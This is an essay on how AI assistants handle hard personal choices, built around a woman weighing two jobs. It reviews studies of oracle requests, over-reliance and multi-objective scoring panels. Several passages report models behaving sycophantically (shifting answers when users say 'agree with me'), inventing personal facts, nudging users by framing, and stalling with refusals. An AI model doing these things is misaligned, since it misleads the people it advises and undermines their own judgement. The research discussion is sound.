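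A model can also report things that aren't there. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that if researchers ask a model to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one, however minor. Cheng and colleagues allowed for this by including a "not applicable" label. One expert read 100 messages with this label and agreed with it for 98.

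Even a perfect label would describe only the message, not what the person wants from the reply. "Should I take the job?" might come from someone who wants an instruction, or from someone who has already accepted the job and wants to hear the objections. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* reports that Stanford researchers studied about 250,000 Claude conversations from April and May 2026 and found that people often delegate work but stay in charge of it. In over half of the conversations, people delegated a task that affected others or was hard to undo, but in nearly three-quarters, people set the direction themselves. These figures also come from a model's answers, which Anthropic says can change with the wording of the researchers' questions.

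### When the adviser is a machine

Cheng and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment to find out whether people treat a chatbot differently from a person. Each of 520 Americans picked a dilemma they faced, such as whether to accept a job offer, said which way they were leaning, and discussed it for six to eight turns. About half knew they were talking to GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rest thought they were talking to another participant, but it was one of the same models posing as a person.

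Oracle requests made up 20.0% of messages to a model presented as an AI and 11.1% of messages to a model presented as a person. Requests for a decision accounted for most of the gap. In opening messages, written before people had seen any reply, the rates were similar (29.7% and 26.4%), and the difference could easily be due to chance. The overall gap therefore emerged mainly during the conversation, and how the models wrote when playing a person may explain much of it. People's leanings moved equally far in both groups.

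Cheng and colleagues tested the effect of a chatbot's behaviour more directly, using 95,405 messages from an earlier three-week study. That study randomly assigned its 1,015 participants to a chatbot that affirmed them, one that challenged them, or a balanced one. Oracle requests made up 5.4% of messages to the affirming chatbot, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the balanced one. Because assignment was random, the chatbots probably caused the difference, though it is only about one message in a hundred. Users seem to ask for a chatbot's verdict more often when it takes sides, whether for or against them.

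### A verdict, a list or a question

In *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?*, Cahyono and Subramanian (2025) put 100 questions about major decisions, including 20 about quitting a job, to five models. GPT-4o asked no questions in 42% of its answers. DeepSeek-Chat asked six or more in 61% of its answers, and o4-mini did so in 51%.

GPT-4o also judged whether the advice was safe, and it gave all five models full marks on questions about quitting a job. The marking scheme came from a style of counselling in which the counsellor avoids telling clients what to do. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored lowest overall, partly because it told people in clearly abusive relationships to leave. Those choices are easy, and an assistant should give a verdict on them. A scheme that marks down every verdict can't distinguish an assistant that recognises a hard choice from one that never gives a verdict.

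Cahyono and Subramanian ordered their scenarios by how likely people were to act, from most to least likely. The models asked more questions about scenarios later in the list, which the researchers attribute to greater ambiguity. But those scenarios may include clear reasons to stay as well as hard choices.

More recent models often supply an answer. When Cheng and colleagues tested several models on the same messages, GPT-5.5 gave a judgement, decision or script more often than the others. In another test, models had to predict what a user wanted before replying. About half the time, GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted that the user wanted a fast answer, while four smaller models almost never did. All of the models gave fewer verdicts when told that the user wanted to work the matter out for herself, so Nadia could get a different kind of answer by adding a sentence that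 says this.

It isn't clear that people mind a chatbot doing the judging for them. Cheng and colleagues showed 198 people pairs of answers, one from an ordinary model and one from a version retrained to leave more of the judging to the user. People preferred the retrained version 46% of the time, or 53% when the researchers told them to suppose they wanted to develop their own interpretation. Both figures differed from an even split by a statistically significant amount, but neither suggests a strong preference either way.

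Some questions have no reliable answer because nobody can see the future. Faisal reports that OpenAI's own staff warned that ChatGPT gave definite replies to questions such as "Will he love me again?" Nadia's question might have no answer even if somebody could see the future.

Often, though, the assistant lacks facts that the user could supply. Litvak and Liu (2026) open *The Severance Problem* with someone who asks "Should I take this job offer?" and doesn't mention that a partner has just lost a job or that a child is dreading a new school. They invented ten people and 30 requests for advice, and gave five models a list of the kinds of fact that might be missing, such as health, dependants and deadlines. With the list, Claude Sonnet 4 raised an average of 5.8 missing facts per answer instead of 2.6, and all five models gave less harmful advice.

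Models given some facts about the person, but no list, made things up in 4–12% of their answers, compared with 1% or fewer when they knew nothing about the person. An assistant that remembered Nadia's salary and her daughter's school might assume that Nadia's mother was in good health. The people were invented and another model, GPT-5.2, did the scoring, so the size of these effects in real conversations is uncertain. The list helps with choices that are hard because information is missing, but it can't show whether a choice would still be hard once the user had answered every question.

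### Agreeing with what the user already thinks

Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic when it agrees with or flatters its users too readily. Cahyono and Subramanian had each model answer on a five-point scale from "no" to "yes" and then pressed it with remarks such as "I don't want to do it. Agree with me." After such remarks, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Chat shifted towards "no" more than 70% of the time, while o4-mini's answers barely changed.

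In Anthropic's study, an automated grader found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations where people sought guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when the user pushed back against Claude and 9% when the user did not. Anthropic then trained its next models on invented conversations about relationships in which users pushed back. It tested the models by having them continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. In conversations about relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6, though other changes between the two models may have contributed.

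Hard choices make sycophancy more difficult to identify. Suppose Nadia tells an assistant that she is leaning towards the laboratory, and a colleague with the same two offers says he would rather stay. If Rabinowicz is right that reason can permit either preference, the assistant could support both of them without flattering either. But it would be wrong to tell Nadia that moving was better and her colleague that staying was. A test that counts every shift towards the user's view as a fault would not distinguish between these two kinds of response.

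### Whether people follow the advice

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, ran a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Most of them talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the first group said they had followed its advice. The figure was 64.8% among people who had discussed careers, and above 60% even for high-stakes advice. Advice on personal problems brought no lasting gain in well-being over a chat about hobbies.

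Someone who followed GPT-4o's advice may only have updated her CV, so these figures do not show that two-thirds of people let it choose their careers. In the control group, 59.5% also said they had followed advice, which puts the effect of discussing a personal problem at about 16 percentage points.

In reviewing earlier work, *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with a bad justification. Advice from chatbots may also deserve some trust. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts ranked advice from language models above the most popular replies on Reddit. But a well-argued case for moving could persuade Nadia even if there were an equally good case for staying, so she would do well to ask for both.

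Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for ones that could lead a user to believe something false, make value judgements that were not her own, or act against her values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of at least one of these harms. Users approved of the risky conversations more often than of others, so training models on approval alone might make the problem worse.

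Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm. Only 0.018% of conversations showed signs that a user had acted against their own values, typically by sending a message Claude had drafted, which they then regretted sending. The true figure is probably higher, because few people return to a chatbot to report their regrets.

This measure could miss a hard choice. If Nadia's two jobs are on a par, neither goes against her values, so she might let Claude choose and never regret it. On Chang's account, she would still have lost something by drifting into the job.

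### Testing for options that have no ranking

None of these studies tested whether a user's options were really unranked. "Should I quit my job?" reads the same from someone who lacks a fact, someone who is avoiding an obvious answer and someone whose options have no ranking. To tell them apart, researchers would need to do several things with each person before the chatbot gave any advice:

1. Agree on a covering consideration, such as how good a life each job would give her, and keep to it.
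2. Help her find out whatever she can about both options.
3. Ask how the options compare, and let her answer that one is better but she can't tell which, or that there is no definite answer. Messerli and Reuter's participants could not say either.
4. Improve one option slightly, check that she regards the change as an improvement, and ask again. Then do the same with the other option.
5. Repeat the questions some days later, to see whether her answers are stable.

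The researchers could then randomly assign people to receive a verdict, a balanced list or a clarifying question, and include a second group whose choices were easy. A good assistant would give people with easy choices a verdict and tell those with hard choices that it had found no ranking of their options. Following people for about a year would show whether those who received a verdict on a hard choice felt differently about their decision from those who decided for themselves.

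Even this would not prove that anyone's options were on a par, because Broome could still attribute stable answers to vagueness, and Forrester to ignorance.

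## Designing AI to recognise a hard choice

Software that makes or guides decisions can't spend days testing each user, so it would have to recognise a hard choice as soon as one came up. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang proposes that engineers build it to do so. She expects machines to make a growing share of people's decisions and doubts that any government could prevent this, so she wants a person to step in wherever two options are on a par. In a sentence that Wang quotes, she says the machine should then "halt its processing and await human input".

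Chang objects that existing systems can only rank one option above another or treat them as equal. In her account, which Michael Cheng reports in *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, designers usually handle competing criteria by giving each a weight and adjusting the weights until the results seem acceptable. Chang thinks this misdescribes options on a par, because no formula determines which of them is best.

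Chang also thinks a machine may not settle such a choice at random. How the options compare doesn't rule out a coin toss if the machine is uncertain, the options are incomparable, or a vague word leaves the matter open. But if the options are on a par, she says, a coin toss is never permissible on that basis. A designer following this rule would need software that could tell parity from vagueness, and philosophers still disagree about which explains choices like Nadia's. It would be safer for the software to refer any important choice to the user whenever it finds no ranking, whatever the reason.

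### The Parity Model

Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a one-year, publicly funded project to build simplified "toy" versions of Chang's framework of the same name. In recruitment, the system would alert the hiring committee when two applicants were on a par. The committee would then decide which values mattered most, and that decision would settle the appointment and change how the system compared later applicants. The team is also developing a language-model app for personal choices. It would work out whether a user's choice was hard, take her through the values at stake and ask what she might commit to. No test results for either tool seem to have appeared yet.

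Chang objects to a machine choosing for Nadia, even if her jobs are on a par and she may reasonably take either. In Cherwell's *Ruth Chang*, an interview from February 2026, Chang compares such a machine to well-meaning parents who choose their child's profession, city and spouse. Each choice might be reasonable, but the child would become the person the parents wanted. According to Michael Cheng, Chang thinks it would not be enough for a machine to predict what someone would commit to, because that person's values and the machine's would diverge unless the person actually committed.

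The design is hard to reconcile with Chang's own theory of commitment. The app could record Nadia's statement that she was committed to her laboratory, but it couldn't determine whether she had drifted. Commitments also don't bind the future. A hiring committee that commits to originality in March may drop it in April, so the system should ask again before applying the March answer to new applicants. But the committee might then judge two similar applicants by different standards, and the one it rejected could fairly complain.

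### One number for each option

Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, drew a more pessimistic conclusion from Chang's work: AI cannot resolve hard choices and should not try. Machine learning needs an objective function, which reduces everything good and bad about a result to a single number for the program to raise or lower. Like the scorecard that put a value on Nadia's weekends, a program that gives each job a single number must rank the jobs or call them equal, so it can't represent them as on a par.

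He uses this to argue against the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal that machines learn what people value by observing their choices. If Chang is right, some of Nadia's reasons will not exist until she commits, so a machine could not learn them from anything she did beforehand.

The argument about numbers proves less than Goodman claims. Engineers could train a program to sort pairs of jobs into four groups: first better, second better, equally good, and on a par. A single number would measure its sorting errors, but the program need not give either job a number. Wang accepts that such training is possible in theory but doubts that anyone could collect enough examples, because people rarely distinguish options that have no ranking from options that are equal or that they are unsure about. Experts could learn to do so, but a small group of them would not be representative.

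Goodman's main example is a company that wants its hiring software to treat men and women fairly. Researchers have proposed more than twenty definitions of fairness for algorithms and proved that three plausible conditions generally can't all hold at once. Goodman infers that the definitions are on a par and that people must commit to one. But two definitions can conflict even if one is better for the purpose, just as Nadia's goals would conflict even if one job were clearly better.

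Wang thinks Chang and Goodman have raised an important question but handled it badly. Chang does not say which kind of AI she means, and Goodman considers only two kinds of machine learning. Neither discusses advanced language models, which can readily describe a choice as hard and explain each option's merits. They also don't explain why machines must recognise hard choices, when people have long relied on ordinary software that can't. Wang also thinks it unhelpful to define hard choices in terms of reasons, since no machine responds to reasons.

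The first two criticisms are fair, although the Parity Model project now includes a language model, and Chang's comparison with parents partly answers the second. The last is less convincing, because the reasons that leave Nadia's choice open are hers. A program could detect that her choice is open without having reasons of its own, as a thermometer can detect a fever.

### Weighted sums and Pareto fronts

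Wang argues that any AI agent that works by optimising faces an Identification Problem, because it can't tell incommensurable options from options that are equal or ranked. He considers the two usual ways of handling several goals at once.

The first is a weighted sum. The planning software in a driverless car typically scores each possible path for safety, comfort, progress and energy use, multiplies each score by a weight, and takes the path with the best total. Suppose an assistant did the same for Nadia, with scores out of ten for career, family and security. It gives moving 9, 4 and 4, and staying 5, 8 and 7. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the totals are:

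- moving: 0.5 × 9 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 4 = 6.5
- staying: 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.2 × 7 = 6.3

The assistant would tell Nadia that moving was better. Its designers could adjust the weights until the totals were equal, but the small improvement argument shows that incommensurable options aren't equal either.

The second method keeps all the Pareto optimal options, known together as the "Pareto front". One group of researchers simulated hundreds of ways to allocate donated livers, discarded any that another beat outright, and left policymakers to choose among the rest. Both of Nadia's jobs are on the front, because moving scores higher for career and staying scores higher for the other two goals. But both jobs would still be on the front in the easy version of her choice, where moving might score 6, 1 and 1.

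Equal options can be on the front too. In Wang's example, one shopper is indifferent between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges, while another has no ranking of the two bundles. Both bundles are on the front for both shoppers, so the front doesn't distinguish indifference from the lack of a ranking. Systems that learn from people's choices have a similar difficulty. Someone who chooses Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may have preferred it all along, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it after thinking it over, and the record of the choice would be the same in each case.

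### A panel that must agree

Wang suggests a remedy based on Hájek and Rabinowicz's idea that options are incommensurable when reason permits more than one ranking of them. The agent would contain several scoring models, each with slightly different weights. If they all rank one option first, the agent prefers that option. If they all give the options equal totals, it is indifferent. If their rankings differ, it classifies the choice as hard.

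Suppose Nadia's panel has two scoring models. The first uses the weights above, and the second weights career at 0.4, family at 0.35 and security at 0.25. Staying scores 6.3 on the first and 6.55 on the second. The table shows how the result changes with the security score for moving.

| Security score for moving | Moving, first model (staying 6.3) | Moving, second model (staying 6.55) | Result |
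|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.1 | 5.5 | Staying is better |
| 4 | 6.5 | 6.0 | Hard choice |
| 4.5 | 6.6 | 6.125 | Hard choice |
| 7 | 7.1 | 6.75 | Moving is better |

At the original score of 4, the models rank moving and staying differently. If the score rises slightly to 4.5, perhaps because the laboratory offers a longer notice period, moving becomes more attractive but the rankings still differ, as they should if the jobs are incommensurable. If it rises to 7, perhaps because the laboratory makes the post permanent, both models rank moving higher. The panel also gets the easy version of the choice right. With scores of 6, 1 and 1, moving totals 3.5 on the first model and 3.0 on the second, well below staying on both.

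This does what neither a single weighted sum nor a Pareto front can do, though Wang has not tested the concept. The panel will almost never find two different options equally good, because their totals would have to match on every weighting. That fits Raz's view that exact equality is rare. Chang might be more concerned that the panel can't distinguish parity from incomparability, because the scoring models could disagree in either case.

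### Who sets the weightings

The result depends heavily on which weightings the panel includes. Suppose the designers include every weighting between the two above, with the weight on career running from 0.4 to 0.5. Moving scores higher than staying only when that weight is above about 0.473. If the designers set the upper limit at 0.47 because they thought a mother should give her career no more than that, every weighting on the panel would favour staying, and Nadia would never learn that a slightly higher limit would have made her choice hard.

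Reporting how many weightings favour each job would not help much, because the share depends on the range the designers choose. Moving scores higher on about 27% of evenly spaced weightings from 0.4 to 0.5. If the designers extended the range to 0.6, the figure would be about 63%, although nothing about Nadia or either job had changed.

In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) apply Chang's idea of parity to the people who build AI systems and the people those systems affect. Because these groups have different interests and unequal power, they regard weighing values as political and want developers to give everyone affected a way to object. Their argument applies most clearly to public decisions such as allocating livers. In a private choice, Nadia has a better claim than any engineer to say how much her career matters, but she can't reasonably give her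 daughter no weight. An assistant could at least show her the limits it was using and let her question them.

The assistant might instead try to learn the weightings by asking Nadia to choose between pairs of imaginary jobs. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, warn that such questions can mislead if people have to pick an answer. Someone may be unable to choose because she is indifferent, as when a runaway trolley could spare either an old sandwich or a plastic bag, or because she is conflicted, as when it could spare either her mother or a thousand strangers. In simulations, a program often needed far fewer questions to learn people's priorities when they could report that they were undecided. So Nadia should be able to answer "I can't rank these", although the simulations don't show how reliably real people would use that answer.

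Even with well-chosen weightings, each scoring model in the panel relies on an exchange rate between the goals, which Chang denies exists. With weights of 0.5 and 0.3, for example, three extra points for career exactly make up for five lost points for family. Wang can reply that no single rate is correct and that the panel uses many rates only to show this. But in every model, a point for family is worth the same whether the score rises from 1 to 2 or from 8 to 9, and Nadia might reasonably reject that. A panel could avoid this assumption because Hájek and Rabinowicz need only rankings of the options, not scores, but it would then need another way to find out which rankings are permissible.

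### No ranking, or doubt about the ranking

The panel can also classify a choice as hard when the person is only missing information. Suppose the security score of 4 for moving is an average. There is a 40% chance that the laboratory renews its two-year contracts, which would make the score 7, and a 60% chance that it doesn't, which would make it 2. The table shows that both scoring models rank moving higher at 7 and staying higher at 2. They disagree only at the average, so the panel would classify the choice as hard even though one telephone call would settle it. An assistant should therefore run the panel separately for each likely outcome before averaging the scores.

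Doubt about the weights is harder to separate from the absence of a ranking. Wang contrasts his panel with robust optimisation, an engineering method that also tries many weights but assumes that one set is correct and unknown. He imagines ethicists who are all certain that several weightings are permissible. They would have no doubt to resolve, yet some choices would still be hard for them. The example shows how doubt differs in principle from the absence of a ranking, but the calculation is the same in both cases. An epistemicist could say that one of Nadia's two weightings is correct and that nobody can find out which, while Broome could treat them as two ways of making "better" precise.

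If a model gives Nadia conflicting answers, that alone is no evidence that her jobs are unranked. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) repeatedly made seven language models choose between two options, such as two people whom a runaway car might hit. The choices were too inconsistent to come from a single ranking with random errors, and a mixture of several rankings often predicted them better. These rankings may not be a usable panel, however, because four of the seven models also seemed to use several rankings when asked which of two American cities had more people. DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices fitted a mixture in which Denver ranked third in some orderings and 41st in another, although it is actually 19th. City populations have a correct ranking, so Chawla and colleagues attribute these results to confusion.

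### Whether current models recognise hard choices

Wang's argument about optimising does not apply directly to a chat assistant, because an assistant that recommends Lisbon isn't choosing a holiday for itself. Wang regards it as an adviser that predicts what a decision-maker might say. He adds that none of the studies he reviewed showed that a language model could identify incommensurable options. Several tests from 2026 offer evidence on whether one can, but none is conclusive.

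Hosseini, Khanna and Xiyuan Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an open model, gpt-oss-120b. If someone ranks four gifts, the ranking alone doesn't determine whether she would rather have the first and fourth together or the second and third. On comparisons like this, all four models almost always chose the bundle containing the top-ranked item, even when that bundle contained nothing else and the other had 20 items. They seldom mentioned that they were making an assumption. When the models could write and run code, they built the same assumption into their programs.

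Adding "there is not enough information to decide" to the possible answers helped on some tasks, but in another it led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose that answer even when the stated preferences settled the question. The person in these puzzles may also have a clear preference that she hasn't mentioned. So Hosseini and colleagues tested whether models notice missing information, which an assistant needs to do for Nadia, but not whether they recognise options that would remain unranked even after she supplied it.

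Other researchers have tested whether models' choices fit standard theories of preference. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that most models almost perfectly satisfied Completeness, the axiom that rules out incommensurable options. But many also tended to favour the first option listed, so a definite answer may reflect only the order of the options. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two acts was morally worse, and found that most sets of choices gave only weak or unstable rankings. Neither result shows that a model recognises a hard choice, because a model can always pick an answer even if the options aren't ranked, and can keep changing its answer without recognising that they aren't.

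A model that declines to pick can also be wrong. *A CAP-like Trilemma for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the claim "both options are equally good" may have no support in the question. If an assistant told Nadia that her options were equally good, she might infer that an extra £1,000 should decide the matter.

A more direct test would give a model the original version of Nadia's choice, the easy one, one with two identical jobs, and one that depends on whether the laboratory renews its contracts. The researchers would then add £1,000 to one salary in each version and ask again. A model that recognised the differences would change its answer for the identical jobs but not for the original pair, and would ask about the contracts in the last version. The test would also need unfamiliar examples, since the lawyer and the clarinettist may well have been in the model's training data.

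### Once the software has found a hard choice

Even an agent that could identify a hard choice would face what Wang calls the Resolution Problem. Resolving a hard choice, in his sense, means deliberating one's way from having no preference to having one. People do this partly by reconsidering what they want. Wang argues that no existing AI agent can change its objectives in a comparable way. Some systems adjust their own reward functions, but only within a framework that people designed for human purposes.

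An agent that can't resolve the choice can ask a person or pick at random. Chang favours asking, which suits a decision like Nadia's that can take weeks, but not one like a driverless car's choice of path, which has to be made in a fraction of a second. Picking at random is faster, and Wang thinks it is perfectly acceptable between Lisbon and Barcelona, though Chang would disagree. Wang is less sure about weightier choices. He suggests that if people ever hold machines responsible for what they do, a machine that picks at random would be less accountable than one that resolves the choice.

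He doesn't conclude that engineers should build machines that can change their own objectives. Such machines might adopt goals that conflict with people's, and their decisions would be harder to explain. People may also want to keep some choices between values for themselves.

Nadia would gain little from such a machine. If an assistant revised its objectives until it preferred the laboratory, she would learn something about the assistant but have no more reason to move than before. In *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, Villiger (2026) argues that AI can help someone create will-based reasons by committing to an option, but that if the values of her options do not determine a rational choice without AI, they will not do so with it.

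## Career, family and security: what an assistant can add

The laboratory has given Nadia until noon on Friday to accept its offer. On Monday she asks the assistant again which job to take. It has no ranking to give her, but it can do a good deal before the deadline and some things afterwards.

### From Monday to Thursday

The assistant could begin with the missing fact most likely to decide the matter. It might ask, "If you knew the laboratory would renew your contract, would you go? And if you knew it wouldn't, would you stay?" Nadia answers yes to both, so she calls the director, who says that the laboratory has renewed about two in five of these posts and can't promise anything. She now has a probability of renewal, but she still can't rank the jobs. If she had said she would go in either case, she wouldn't have needed to call.

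Nadia can't investigate everything by Friday. Elson takes more care choosing avocados than bananas at the supermarket, although little more is at stake, because an avocado is more likely to be bad. Nadia should likewise read the new contract and any custody agreement before she compares neighbourhoods. After a while the assistant may be able to tell her truthfully that it can't think of any more questions whose answers would change her mind, though it can't rule out that some exist.

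The assistant can also look for a third option. It might ask, "Does your institute know about the offer? It might let you lead a group of your own." If the institute gave Nadia a laboratory of the same size at £60,000, she would gain as much for her career as by moving, and she would keep her permanent post and stay near her mother. The assistant can tell that this would be better than either job without weighting her goals. An option that is better than only one of the jobs can still narrow the choice. Moving with a right to return after a year is better than moving without one, so Nadia can rule out the move without that right, though she may be no closer to choosing between the improved move and staying. Some compromises are not improvements. Working alternate weeks in each city might leave her unable to run her laboratory properly, and her daughter might never know when she will be home.

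Suppose the institute refuses to give Nadia a group, and the assistant asks, "If the laboratory offered you £61,000, would that settle it?" If she would welcome the money but says no, she does not regard the jobs as equally good, and she can stop looking for a small advantage to decide between them. If she says yes, the assistant should ask whether an extra £1,000 in her present job would settle it the other way. If it would not, she was probably already leaning towards the laboratory.

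The more practical question is "What would settle it?" Nadia replies that a permanent contract would. She hadn't thought of asking for one, and she has little to lose by asking. Her answers show how the jobs seem to her, which is enough to guide a negotiation. They don't show which theory of such choices is right, because Raz, Chang, Broome and the epistemicists could all accept them.

The assistant can tell Nadia which priorities favour which job. If it has scored each job for career, family and security, it might say, "On these scores, moving comes out ahead only if your career counts for nearly half of the total. Does it?" The calculation doesn't show how much her career ought to count. Nadia may be surprised by how much weight her career would need. Or she may reply that she doesn't think about her mother in percentages, and then the assistant should drop the subject.

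When the assistant helps her make a goal more specific, it should ask "What would count as letting your mother down?" before either of them finds out how much time the laboratory would let her spend at home. Otherwise she could adjust her answer to fit the laboratory's terms. Her answer will show which facts about the jobs matter to her.

The assistant can also describe what Nadia would have to accept with each choice. It could say, "If you go, your mother will sometimes ring on a bad day, and you won't be able to go to her. If you stay, you will read about that laboratory's results while you work on somebody else's project." On Chang's view, this may help Nadia find out which life she can put her will behind. The description can't tell her how she will feel in a year. Elson notes that people who move to the countryside may come to love it or to hate the commute, and that this may depend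 on whether an obnoxious neighbour takes the same train.

### "Just tell me"

By Thursday evening the laboratory has turned down Nadia's request for a permanent contract. She has done everything the assistant suggested, and she writes, "Just tell me."

The assistant has good reasons to answer. She is an adult, she has asked a plain question, and she has already heard that the assistant found no ranking. She would lose sleep by deliberating further and would probably achieve nothing. If she has not replied by noon, the offer lapses and she stays in her current job, so an assistant that keeps refusing to answer helps keep her there. If her reasons permit either job, she does nothing wrong by taking whichever one the assistant names. She does not wrong her mother or her daughter, since the comparison already took account of what she owes them. This last point holds only if she and the assistant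 made the comparison carefully.

One objection is that a verdict implies a ranking. "You should take the job" normally means that Nadia has most reason to take it, and nobody has established that. The assistant can avoid saying anything false by calling its answer a pick, but she may later forget that it was only a pick. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which AI advice gave people a false sense of certainty even when the advice was wrong.

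Another objection is that an assistant that always says "stay" affects far more people than a friend who does the same. Suppose 10,000 people face choices like Nadia's and, without advice, half would move. If the assistant tells all of them to stay, 6,000 follow its advice and the other 4,000 split evenly, then 8,000 will stay. Perhaps none of them has made a mistake, but employers in other cities have lost 3,000 of their 5,000 recruits because one assistant gave everyone the same advice. Cheng and colleagues warn that if many people defer to the same few systems, their decisions will become more alike and the companies behind those systems will gain influence over what people value.

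Chang objects that nobody can commit on another person's behalf, and Cherwell reports that she extends this to machines "however sophisticated". This doesn't rule out recommendations, because an assistant can recommend an option without committing the person to it. Nadia could hear "take the laboratory" and then put her will behind running it. She could also drift into the job because the assistant recommended it, but Chang told Cherwell only that drifting "would be a shame".

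None of these objections justifies a flat refusal, but together they limit what the assistant should say. It should first tell Nadia that it has found no ranking. If she still wants a pick, it should give her one, say how it arrived at it, and leave her room to reject it. A random pick has an advantage here, since it would not send everyone the same way:

"I haven't found that either job is better for you, and I doubt another hour would change that. I chose at random and got the laboratory. There are good reasons both to go and to stay. If you feel disappointed when you read this, I'd like to hear why before you reply to them."

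Chang would object to deciding by chance, and Wang thinks that doing so often seems unfitting in a choice as serious as the one Sartre's student faced. In this reply, though, the random pick decides nothing until Nadia accepts it. She may still find it flippant. The assistant could then offer a recommendation that depends on her priorities, such as "Go if you would most regret never having run a laboratory", although she may feel that this only leaves her to answer the question herself.

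The assistant also has less reason to choose for her if she asks it to make all her decisions. Cheng and colleagues worry that people who rely on AI as an oracle will lose practice at living with uncertainty and making their own judgements. Choosing for her once, the night before a deadline, is unlikely to have that effect. If it were her fifth such request that week, the assistant would do better to point out how often she was asking.

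### How the answer changes with the theory

If Raz is right, the assistant can pick an option for Nadia without much worry. It could truthfully tell her that she has good reasons to move and that they justify moving, as long as it didn't say that moving is better or that her reasons for moving are stronger than her reasons for staying. She would still be choosing by an act of will when she decided to go along with the pick.

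If Chang is right, a pick is incomplete because it gives Nadia no new reason to accept the offer and move. After making its pick, the assistant should ask, "Is there something about the laboratory that you can put yourself behind?" If there is, Nadia may give herself most reason to go by committing to it. If nothing comes to mind, she may still go, since her given reasons permit it, but the assistant will not have helped her make the commitment that Chang values most in such a choice.

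If Broome is right that it is vague which option is better, the assistant should not assert that moving is better. It could still give her a verdict by a more precise standard if it told her that it had chosen that standard itself. It would also need to remember its own advice, because if it told her on Monday to turn down £61,000 and on Friday to accept £60,000, it would definitely have given her bad advice at least once.

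Defenders of the vagueness account disagree about whether Nadia may take either job. Elson thinks either would be acceptable, but he reports that Susanna Rinard thinks it is indeterminate whether each option in such a case is permissible. On her view, the assistant could tell Nadia that neither job would definitely be a mistake, but it should not say that either is definitely fine.

Elson also considers what follows if all reasons come from desires. People have some control over their desires, so they can indirectly change their reasons. If it is indeterminate which of two options someone has most reason to choose, she may see a therapist to strengthen her desire for either one. Nadia might similarly ask the assistant to help her look forward to the laboratory. But if she has most reason to stay, Elson's view implies that she shouldn't try to talk herself out of staying, which is what the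 assistant would be helping her do.

### Two ways to be wrong

An assistant can invent a ranking. If it tells Nadia that moving has the higher score, it implies that staying would be a mistake. She might then leave her mother because of a tiny difference in scores that depends on weights she never chose, or stay and blame herself for ignoring the better option.

The assistant can also say that neither option is better when one is worse. Suppose Nadia mentions in passing that her daughter's father would probably win custody if she moved. Replying "Both paths have real value, and only you can decide" is kind, but she might then move and lose custody. This error is easy to miss because the reply offends nobody and, if Nadia later regrets moving, the assistant didn't tell her to go. Elson adds that vagueness can make it unclear whether a choice lacks a ranking at all. The assistant should therefore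 say that it has found no ranking, which it can know, rather than that none exists.

Nadia can test for both errors by changing the case. If the assistant says that moving is better, she can ask whether it would still say so if her family counted for a little more. If the answer changes within the range of priorities she finds reasonable, the ranking depended on the assistant's choice of weights. If it says that neither job is better, she can ask about the same laboratory at £45,000, and then at £30,000. If it still finds the choice evenly matched at £30,000, it isn't comparing the jobs.

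A false tie usually does more harm than an invented ranking, because it can lead Nadia to a much worse job. If neither job is better, an invented ranking misleads her about her reasons but doesn't lead her to a worse job. The assistant therefore has a reason to speak up when it sees a large gap, which is also the easiest kind to see. In most cases it could avoid a false tie by looking for a single decisive fact, such as the custody agreement, before saying that the choice is up to her.

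### Order, emphasis and wording

An assistant can push Nadia towards one job without recommending it, by how it describes the choice. "You could take up your own laboratory or remain in your current role" and "You could keep your secure post or leave your mother for a temporary contract" both accurately describe the same two jobs, but which job a person leans towards might well depend on which sentence they read.

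Questions can have the same effect. If the assistant asks six questions about her mother's health and one about the laboratory, Nadia will spend most of the evening thinking about her mother. Elson gives the example of someone who ought to give up smoking but could make himself less likely to do so by dwelling on how horrible withdrawal will be. What he imagines may be accurate, but he has thought about only one side, and his desires have changed as a result. When Nadia's reasons don't settle the choice, a small push like this could decide it.

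The assistant can't avoid every influence, because it has to mention one job first. It can describe both jobs as things she would be doing, rather than one as an opportunity and the other as a loss, and give the daily demands of each in similar detail. It can also offer to repeat the comparison in the opposite order, which helps check the assistant for bias too, since many models favour the option that comes first. But if one job has more against it, listing three advantages and three drawbacks for each would also suggest a false tie.

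### After she has decided

At ten on Friday morning, Nadia decides to move. The assistant can now help without comparing her options. "Shall we ask your institute for a year's unpaid leave before you resign?" it might say. "I can draft that now, and then the acceptance." It could also help her find a carer for the weeks when she is away, list what she needs to tell her daughter's school, and put her mother's operation in the calendar. This help may make the move go more smoothly, though it doesn't show that moving was the better choice.

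A bad assistant would draft the acceptance and add, "Are you sure you've thought about your mother?" even though she has thought about little else since Monday. Cheng and colleagues point out that a language model will keep discussing an unresolvable question for as long as the user likes, which may encourage people to go over a difficult situation repeatedly when they would be better off accepting it or acting.

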